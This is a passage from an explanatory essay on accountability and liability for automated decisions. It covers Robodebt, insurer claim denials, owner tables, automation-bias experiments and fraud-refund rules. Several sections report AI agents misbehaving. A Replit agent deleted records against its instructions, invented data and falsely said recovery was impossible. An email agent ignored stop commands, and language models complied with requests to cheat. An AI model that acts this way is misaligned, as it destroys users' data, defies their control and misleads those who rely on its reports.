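The errors in Australia's Robodebt scheme came from a flawed calculation, not a software fault. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with annual income figures from the tax office. Where the two differed, the system could divide the annual figure equally among the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Averaging the A$13,000 total would show earnings of A$500 in every fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden income while on benefits.

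Under the earlier process, officials generally checked a discrepancy themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the agency told recipients to explain the discrepancy, often with payslips from several years before. If they did not respond or could not find the payslips, the system could raise a debt based on averaged income. The agency had removed most of the human checking, so it did not need a reviewer's signature.

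In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the same court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement provided A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

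The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention the problem. The Commission put the scheme's savings at about A$406 million and its costs at about A$971 million. Like the Post Office, the government lost money, but the officials who had promised savings did not have to repay it.

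Robodebt is stronger evidence than Horizon that an organisation may go ahead despite a specific warning. The government had legal advice before the scheme started, and anyone who understood averaging could see that the method would give wrong results for people with irregular work. Horizon's faults were harder to see from outside, although Fujitsu's engineers knew of several.

### Automated refusals in American health insurance

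The allegations against two American health insurers resemble these cases but remain largely unproven. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported on one of them, Cigna, for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna's system compared a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. Doctors then signed refusals in batches. According to company documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

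Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had promised medical review but supplied only a signature. Cigna admits using the system but denies that it is AI. It says the system is simple technology for sorting claims, that it was used only for low-cost procedures patients had already had, and that it helped Cigna pay doctors faster. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue.

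The case against the other insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the estimate to override doctors and stop paying for care. UnitedHealth admits using the tool but says it only helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage.

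The complaint alleges an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that the company or a judge reversed. That rate cannot be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that is right, the company could keep most of the gains from its wrong refusals even if it lost every appeal. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, partly because the insurance documents said that clinical staff would make coverage decisions.

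Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Robodebt's unlawful debts and Horizon's false shortfalls, by contrast, are established facts. The insurance cases are still useful because they concern how much thought a doctor must give a recommendation before the decision counts as the doctor's own, an issue that barely arises in the other two.

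### Asking a machine to cheat

Managers rarely tell a system to cheat and are more likely to give it a target, such as lower spending, without specifying how to meet it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they can avoid doing so explicitly.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point reported. Honest reports would have earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would have earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had to let a simple program report for them, and each instructed it in a different way.

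| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program with rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A program with training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

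In a second experiment with 801 people, about half chose to delegate, regardless of the kind of instruction offered. The rates among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first experiment.

The 15% figure may exaggerate how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. A participant who moved it one notch towards profit may not have thought of this as lying. However, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead of the categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial, so the direction of the result seems sound.

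Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI system. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that people asked more of it from machines than from humans. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although complying would have earned them more.

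In a further experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for tax, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They wanted slightly more cheating from machines than from people in this task, intending an AI system to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human agent 85.0%. Across the tax and die tasks, human agents followed about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. The AI systems followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

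Köbis and colleagues also tested three guardrails, each a short message telling the AI system to behave honestly. One appealed to fairness and integrity in general, another said that misreporting a die roll was dishonest, and the last prohibited misreporting outright. They placed each message either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations, but the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the request. That combination also worked best in the tax task, but it is the hardest to use widely because somebody has to write a prohibition for each task, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

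All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current systems may comply at different rates. The finding about the dial does not depend on any particular model, because that program was a few lines of ordinary code.

A laboratory game cannot show how an institution behaves. Each participant acted alone, for a few cents, with no manager, legal department or colleague who might object. Nobody asked them to justify the result afterwards, so the experiments measured willingness to cheat, not success in avoiding blame. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out social elements such as collusion, and that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An official who sets a savings target in writing leaves a record, and the Royal Commission on Robodebt was able to use such a record. The experiments do make it more plausible that decent people in an office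 will accept a goal even when they would refuse to order its consequences directly.

### Discretion and honest mistakes

Automation can also protect people from officials' bias and inconsistency. An official who decides benefit claims by hand can favour a friend, punish a rude applicant or be stricter at certain times of day, and each decision may look reasonable by itself. Software applies the same rule to everyone. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) described how Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines had automated most of their routine decisions and left individual officials little discretion. But they thought much of this discretion had moved to the systems' designers, who were harder for citizens or courts to reach.

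A uniform rule has an advantage when it is wrong, because showing the error in a single case can discredit the rest. Robodebt applied the same faulty method to hundreds of thousands of people, so once the government conceded that averaging was invalid in one case, the scheme could not continue for long. Unfair decisions by thousands of separate officials would have been much harder to expose. Returning every decision to human judgement would therefore be a poor response to Horizon or Robodebt.

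The harm did not necessarily begin as a deliberate plan. Nobody designed Horizon to invent shortfalls, and Freeths attributes the failure to a series of choices over several years rather than one decision. In the Robodebt class action, Justice Murphy was not persuaded that the government had known the scheme was unlawful, and he recalled the saying that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. The Royal Commission, which later had much more evidence about what officials had known, was harsher. The Horizon inquiry has yet to publish its conclusions on individuals, so it is too early to say how many people at the Post Office or Fujitsu knowingly concealed the truth.

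An honest mistake can still become a way of avoiding blame if the organisation learns of it and leaves the affected people to disprove it. To check for this, a practitioner could compare how quickly an office corrects errors that cost it money with how quickly it corrects errors that earn it money. If the payments office stops a wrong "pay" within a week but leaves a wrong "hold" in place for a year, it has a problem to correct, whether or not anybody intended it.

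## Naming the person who answers for each decision

A wrong "hold" can last a year because nobody has the job of correcting it. To prevent that, the payments office can give each automated output an owner. Somebody has to work out who that should be for each output, since a single "hold" may involve the software's provider, the IT department, the head of payments and a reviewer, and the organisation chart doesn't show which of them should own it.

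### Tracing an output to a person

The first step is to list every automated output that affects somebody. In the payments office, money leaves or stays, a supplier gets an email, or a request closes, and the person making the list asks whether software caused or recommended each of these. Starting from effects is safer than starting from known AI systems, because a list of those would miss features that arrived inside ordinary software and tools that staff set up without telling anyone. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, 70% reported that teams were deploying technology faster than IT departments could track it, according to People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems*.

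The same five questions then apply to each output on the list:

1. Who approved its use? This means whoever accepted that the output could have this effect. The person who bought the software may have agreed to much less.
2. Who sees its errors? Wrong outputs have to reach this person in the normal course of work, through complaints, corrections or accounts that don't balance.
3. Who can stop it? This person needs a working control, and permission to use it without a meeting.
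4. Who must explain it? A supplier or an auditor should be able to put a question to this person and get reasons.
5. Who hears when it changes? Changes include a new version from the provider, an edited instruction, a new source of data and wider access.

Each answer should name someone who works there now, knows they are on the list and agrees that they can do what it requires. The quickest check is to pick one output from last week and call the people named beside it.

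The third answer also needs to be tested. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who let an AI agent sort her email. When it began deleting messages in bulk, she repeatedly sent it commands to stop from her phone. On paper she could stop it, but the agent kept deleting until she shut down the process herself.

The fifth question matters because small changes can have large effects. At a big American retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions caused false refund and cancellation messages to go to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* repeats this account from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and stands to gain from such stories.

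Here is the table for the payments office, with invented names.

| Output | Who approved its use | Who sees its errors | Who can stop it | Who must explain it | Who hears of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay" recommendation | Harris, head of payments | Doyle, who reconciles the accounts | Harris | Harris | Harris and Doyle |
| "Hold" recommendation | Harris | Novak, who handles supplier complaints | Novak | Novak | Harris and Novak |
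| Email asking a supplier for documents | Novak | Novak, who reads the replies | Novak | Novak | Novak |
| Closing a request after 30 days on hold | "It came with the software" | Nobody, because closed requests leave the queue | The provider's help desk | "The payments team" | A shared mailbox |

An output has an owner only if the same person is listed under both "can stop it" and "must explain it". Harris owns the "pay" recommendation and Novak owns the "hold" recommendation. Wrong payments and wrong holds are discovered in different places, so Doyle sees one kind and Novak sees the other. If Harris has a savings target, it also helps that someone else receives the complaints about holds.

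The last row has no valid answer. Nobody decided that requests should close after 30 days, since the setting was on when the software arrived. The help desk can change it but knows nothing about the suppliers, and the row needs one person who can be asked to explain the decision, not a team. The setting also lets the office keep money it owes, because a supplier who is slow to find evidence loses the request altogether. Harris should switch it off until somebody accepts responsibility for it. If switching an output off would do more harm than leaving it on, as with a fraud check, the head of the organisation can take responsibility temporarily, with a date for handing it over.

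The table also can't name the AI system, although some companies now list AI agents on their organisation charts. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues tested how this affects checking, as reported in SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026). They gave 1,261 managers, directors and executives five documents containing deliberate mistakes and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. They told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that a colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had.

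Across the 813 responses the researchers judged reliable, the label made little difference. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee monitored Alex-3's work 16% less than the tool's. Gaetano, in *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*, quotes a paper with a matching result on accountability. At such companies, the "employee" label reduced the share of accountability that managers assigned to the manager by about nine percentage points and increased the system's share by about eight. Because the effect appears in one subgroup and hardly at all in the full sample, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but companies can leave the software off the organisation chart in the meantime at no expense.

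### What managers answer when asked

Wharton Human-AI Research, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, asked about responsibility in its yearly survey with the market research firm GBK Collective. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents the results, published on 13 October 2026. The full sample was 1,416 leaders and employees in the United States, including more than 1,000 managers, directors, executives, owners and founders, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

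The question, in paraphrase, was who should answer when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur gives this split:

| Who should answer | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | One quarter |
| That employee's manager | One quarter |
| The company's risk team | One quarter |
| The AI vendor | 10% |
| Unsure | 10% |

This split is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks, because the respondents work for many different companies, and each company could have a clear rule that differs from the others'. But a remark by Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, suggests that some don't have one. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, reports that Korst told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders the question, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

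A survey by Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy, comes closer to measuring whether people know the rule in their own company. Only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members (Gerut, 2026, *Companies are spending trillions on AI*). It seems more likely that the board members are further from the day-to-day arguments, though they may be better informed than the executives.

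The answers a survey offers also affect its result. The research company GWI asked British business leaders who was responsible when a decision based on AI went wrong. According to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 34% chose shared responsibility, 23% the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. They blamed the provider about twice as often as respondents in the Wharton survey did, and their most common answer, shared responsibility, would be invalid in the payments office's table. Sharing responsibility may be fair, but a supplier who wants a "hold" lifted still needs to know whom to contact.

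Báo Hà Tĩnh adds that 48% of the managers in the Wharton survey let AI carry out work only after a person approves it, and another 35% use it for suggestions or drafts. The other 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks. In most of these workplaces, somebody's approval is therefore on record. Whether it is fair to hold that person responsible for an error depends on what they approved.

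### Approving a task and approving an operation

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a product on top of a database of business contacts, using an AI coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build programs by describing them. He had set limits for the agent and written the important ones in capital letters. According to Huang, the agent worked well enough for eight days, then deleted the records of 1,206 executives on the ninth. It also invented some 4,000 user records, and when Lemkin asked whether the lost data could be recovered, it incorrectly replied that it could not.

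Lemkin had approved the task of building a product, but not deleting the contacts, which the task did not require. Huang separates three levels: the task a user describes in ordinary language, the individual operations the agent carries out, and the outcome. Permission at one level does not carry over to the next. If Harris tells an agent to clear the backlog of old requests, she has not agreed to let it delete them.

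Requiring approval for every operation doesn't solve the problem, for two reasons. Users stop reading the requests because of the approval fatigue already described, and a series of individually reasonable steps can still end badly. Huang imagines a record that contains 47 approvals from a user but no indication of where the steps were leading.

A more workable table has a separate row for each operation that is hard to undo, such as deleting records, sending money, writing to outsiders or changing access rights. Each of these operations has its own owner, who can forbid it or limit its total effect, for example by requiring the agent to pause after changing 50 records. The software that controls access has to enforce the limit, because an agent can ignore a written instruction, even one in capital letters like Lemkin's.

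The third question is who could stop the deletion, and Replit partly could, because it decided what the agent could access by default, although Lemkin chose what to ask of it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. The incident also shows why the "Who must explain it" column must name a person. The agent's explanation was wrong on the most important point, whether the data was recoverable, and anyone who believed the agent would have given up on recovering the data.

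An interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, led to a public argument about who is at fault for such events. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes in December 2025, and that the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour interruption.

In a published reply, Amazon attributed the event to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. An engineer's role had wider permissions than it should have, and in Amazon's view the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon added that the interruption had affected only the service customers use to examine their costs, and only in one region. It had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access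 to live systems.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it would rather blame a setting than the tool, and the newspaper relied on people it did not identify. The two accounts could both be true, since a tool can choose a destructive step and succeed because somebody gave it too much access. But "user error" doesn't specify which user. One person may have run the tool, another set the role's permissions, and a third decided that one engineer's approval was enough for live systems. Someone also set the internal target for using the AI tool that Huang mentions. A properly completed table would include each of these people, and the engineer who ran the tool might own none of the decisions that mattered. Amazon added peer review, which suggests that it also saw a problem beyond one engineer's mistake.

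### Whether answerable people check more carefully

The case for naming an owner depends largely on the idea that people will check an output better if they must answer for it. Three experiments tested versions of this idea, and their results conflict.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000) supports making people answer for their decisions. Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed an event and sometimes recommended the wrong action. Some students were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others had to account for a narrower part of the job, such as their speed, and a comparison group did not have to account for anything. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy checked the aid more, missed fewer events and followed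 bad advice less often.

By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found in a 1998 flight simulator study of about 25 professional pilots that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer mistakes. But the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

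In the third experiment, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to imagine that they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. The researchers had built three errors into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening each applicant's page.

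A control group of 28 got basic instructions. Another 33 people also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The remaining 32 read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

In the first task, the people warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. Those told of their responsibility opened 10.5. Their difference from the control group could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from about four fewer pages to eight more. But that range includes nearly twice as much checking as in the control group, so the result doesn't prove that responsibility has no effect. The warning did not lead to better choices.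 Out of five suitable applicants, the warned group found an average of 4.39 in each task, while the control group found 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Most participants were close to the maximum, so there was little room to improve.

Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for why responsibility showed no effect. The first comes from earlier research in which people decided better when they had to answer for how they made a decision, but not when they had to answer for how it turned out. This poorly fits the students in the flight task, who improved when they had to answer for accuracy, which is a result. The second is that everybody in a laboratory expects the researchers to judge them, so the control group feels responsible too. This fits the pilots well, since they answer for their flying throughout their careers and a reminder adds little.

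The hiring experiment doesn't show whether participants who read about the data protection law felt more responsible. They agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard out of responsibility (3.5 points out of 5, against 2.6). But the statement both groups rated mentioned the law, and only the first group had read about it.

The difference is probably that the warning gave participants a reason to expect errors and some idea of what to look for, while the notice only told them they were responsible. An email from Harris reminding reviewers of their responsibility is therefore unlikely to achieve much. She would do better to tell them which kinds of invoice the system gets wrong and to ask now and then how they checked one. Adding a second name to the row might not help either. In another flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues cite, two-person crews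 were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

None of the participants in these experiments was an owner in Harris's position. They checked outputs one at a time, but an owner can also demand better data, or change or stop the system. Those powers may matter more than any improvement in attention, and the experiments did not measure their effect.

### When a name makes things worse

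Naming the wrong person in the table can do harm, and the most common mistake is to choose somebody without authority. People Matters reports that in the IBM survey, 67% of heads of information and technology had to answer for AI systems that they did not fully control. That figure probably overstates the problem, because "fully" is a strict standard and IBM sells software for governing AI. The payments office can test for authority by checking whether Novak can suspend the "hold" recommendations without asking Harris. If she has to ask, Harris owns them, whoever is named in the table.

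Catalyst, a non-profit that works on workplace inclusion, argues that governing AI depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into decision rights, performance systems and managers' authority. Its evidence is a survey of 2,891 European leaders about inclusive workplace culture, which it applies to AI by analogy. Catalyst is right about authority, but organisations don't have to choose between naming an owner and building in accountability. Somebody has to hold the decision rights, and suppliers need a name to know who that is.

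Appointing one senior executive for all AI is also no substitute for naming a person for each decision. A chief AI officer who answers for hundreds of outputs could explain only a few of them to a supplier. Business Wire reports that 58% of organisations with a chief AI officer had strong returns from AI, compared with 24% of those that gave the job to an existing executive. However, these figures measure returns, not errors, and companies that already do well with AI may be more likely to create the post.

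Organisations can also choose somebody too junior, who becomes the moral crumple zone when the system fails. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, an experiment by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, helps explain why blaming that person seems fair to onlookers. Participants worked in pairs with automated systems of differing ability. One made decisions with the system's help while the other watched. Observers gave too little weight to the system's ability when they judged the user's responsibility, so they overrated the user's contribution to the outcome when the system was highly capable.

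The users were also biased. They tended to blame bad outcomes on the system rather than on their own limits, so their testimony needs checking too. But managers are usually in the observer's position. Suppose the payments system is much better at spotting false invoices than any reviewer. A reviewer who overrules it will usually make things worse, and one who follows it will sometimes approve a false invoice. Harris sees only the false invoice and the approval. Before blaming the reviewer, she should ask what a competent person with the same information and the same few minutes would have done.

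Punishment also makes people stop reporting errors. In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they recorded more. Her explanation was that nurses in those units felt able to report errors, though eight units are too few to be sure. An owner who loses a bonus for each recorded error has a similar reason to stop looking for errors, since that is the easiest way to record fewer.

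American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots generally avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional rule violation to a programme run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The payments office could similarly promise Doyle that an honest mistake will not count against him if he reports it within a few days, but will if he conceals it. He would still have to explain the mistake, and the office would not have to protect a reviewer who took a bribe.

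## Deciding who pays when an output is wrong

The payments office can promise Doyle that an honest mistake won't count against him, but if he lets a false invoice through, the money is still gone. The office may absorb that loss, or recover it from an insurer or the software vendor. A wrong "hold" leaves the unpaid supplier with the loss. Who pays matters for security as well as fairness, because people spend money to prevent losses they would otherwise bear.

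### The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If someone else bears the cost, the party who could prevent the accident cheaply has little reason to do so.

Suppose a flaw in the payments system causes 200,000 of losses a year (all the figures in this example are invented). The provider, which supplies the system, could prevent them with a safeguard costing 50,000. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system and here means the office, could prevent them only by hiring more reviewers for 120,000. The provider's safeguard is clearly the better choice, but the provider compares its cost only with the losses it would have to bear. If its share is *s*, it buys the safeguard when

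*s* × 200,000 > 50,000,

which means when *s* is above 25%.

| Provider's share of the losses | What the safeguard saves the provider | Provider's net gain from buying it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −50,000 |
| 10% | 20,000 | −30,000 |
| 25% | 50,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 100,000 | +50,000 |
| 100% | 200,000 | +150,000 |

If the office bears all the losses, it hires the reviewers, and prevention costs 70,000 more than necessary. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people can avoid such waste by bargaining. The office could pay the provider 80,000 to install the safeguard, and both would gain. But the office has to know that the flaw and the safeguard exist. Bargaining is harder if the losses fall on suppliers whose invoices are wrongly put on hold, because they have no contract with the provider and probably don't know its name.

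The provider will also pay less than its legal share, because some victims never claim. If it is liable for every loss but victims claim for only one in five, it pays 40,000 and still has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

Splitting losses equally can also discourage worthwhile safeguards, because a party that bears half the losses will buy only those that prevent losses of at least twice their cost. The 50,000 safeguard passes that test, but if the 120,000 reviewers were the only remedy, neither party would hire them alone.

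### Disputed cash withdrawals

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gave the best-known example of this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund it or prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without the bank's records. According to Anderson, banks in those three countries became careless and then suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

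The American rule invited false claims, but Anderson's earlier paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) gave an estimate that these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. The British rule could ruin an honest customer. John Munden, a police constable, complained about withdrawals he said he had not made, and his building society insisted its system was secure. A court convicted him of attempted fraud in 1994. He won his appeal two years later, after the building society refused to let a defence expert examine its systems.

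Anderson compared only four countries, whose banking systems differed in many ways besides liability, and he had appeared as an expert witness for customers. His account shows that the incentive is plausible, but not how much of the difference it explains. British law has since moved closer to the American rule for payments that a customer did not authorise.

### Refunds for push-payment fraud

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal deceives people into sending money. For a long time, British banks could refuse refunds because the customer had authorised the payment. From 2019, many followed a voluntary code under which the sending bank usually refunded the customer. In 2023, the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17%.

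Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who ignored clear warnings or otherwise failed to take care, but only if the failure amounted to gross negligence and the customer's vulnerability did not contribute to the fraud. It can also deduct up to £100 from a refund.

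The new rule changed some banks' incentives more than others'. It imposed a large new cost on recipients' banks, which hold the accounts that criminals use and had previously paid almost nothing, and on sending banks outside the code. A sending bank that already refunded most of its customers could now recover half of each refund from the recipient's bank, so its incentive to stop outgoing fraud may even have weakened.

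The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the scheme.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Fraudulent payments a month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

After adjusting for seasonal changes, the value of fraud fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%.

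Interviews with the firms suggest how this happened. At one firm outside the old code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls. The firm added machine-learning models, held risky payments for checking and monitored incoming money more closely, and it called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that had already been refunding customers mostly said they had sped up improvements they were already planning.

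From October 2023 the regulator also published figures on how much fraud the largest banks handled and refunded. Firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with competitors. Frontier Economics found little evidence that the publicity changed their fraud controls, so in this case the requirement to pay seems to have mattered much more than disclosure.

In the 18 months to 31 March 2026, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). This is higher than the 65% in the table because it leaves out most losses that the rule doesn't cover. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified, and firms rejected 3% for lack of care. The regulator sees no sign that customers have become much less careful, but this is weak evidence because firms told Frontier Economics that the lack-of-care exception was hard to use even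 against customers they thought careless.

### What else could explain the fall

The refund rule's effect is hard to isolate because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group, and other measures arrived at about the same time. In October 2023 and again in October 2024, Britain extended a service that checks whether a recipient's name matches the account. On 30 October 2024, the government gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments. The largest banks had been checking names since 2020, so much of the benefit from name checks probably came earlier. The effect of longer payment delays is harder to separate from that of the refund rule.

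The pattern across firms may also exaggerate the effect. Firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to improve the next year even if nobody does anything, and firms with weak controls had more easy improvements available. Chance alone is unlikely to explain falls of 52% to 94% at all five of the worst firms, but it could explain part of them.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disputes this account and reports that push-payment fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts claims by the date a firm closed them, whereas Frontier Economics counted payments by the date they were made and included only those reported within six months. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it. Some of the rise therefore reflects older fraud, while Frontier Economics' evaluation missed many frauds from the scheme's first year that take longer to be reported. UK Finance's figures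 also include business and international payments.

Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics put the firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting those costs from the £73 million fall leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If we also add an assumed £18 million fall in fraud not yet reported and attribute the whole rise in international fraud to the rule, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

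Another complaint, from UK Finance, is that banks may not always be able to stop fraud most cheaply. About 30% of fraud by value starts on online platforms and 31% through calls and texts, but the companies running those services pay nothing under the scheme. UK Finance has an obvious interest in sharing the cost, though its point follows directly from Calabresi's argument. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on changes for December 2026.

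The evidence supports the claim that firms invest more in prevention when they become responsible for the losses. It is less clear how much total fraud fell, because some of it probably moved elsewhere.

### Liability for software in Europe and California

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, and older ones stay under rules from 1985.

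The Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer of Matthias's self-adjusting lift therefore could not easily avoid liability by showing that the lift had changed its own program.

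The executive who missed a meeting because of that lift would still get no compensation. The Directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for damage to property used only for work or loss of data used for professional purposes. A purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination does not qualify by itself, so the Directive does not cover a supplier's unpaid invoice or the fare that Jake Moffatt overpaid.

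Its rules on evidence would have helped people in disputes like those over Horizon. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
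- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but a company no longer gains simply by withholding records it controls.

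A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped with some of the losses that the product rules omit. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October. A supplier whose invoice is wrongly put on hold therefore has to rely on national law, which varies by country.

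California addressed a narrower problem in Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be making this argument, and the airline lost even without such a statute. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else shares the fault. The law doesn't decide how a provider and a deployer should divide the damages.

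### Workday and the employers

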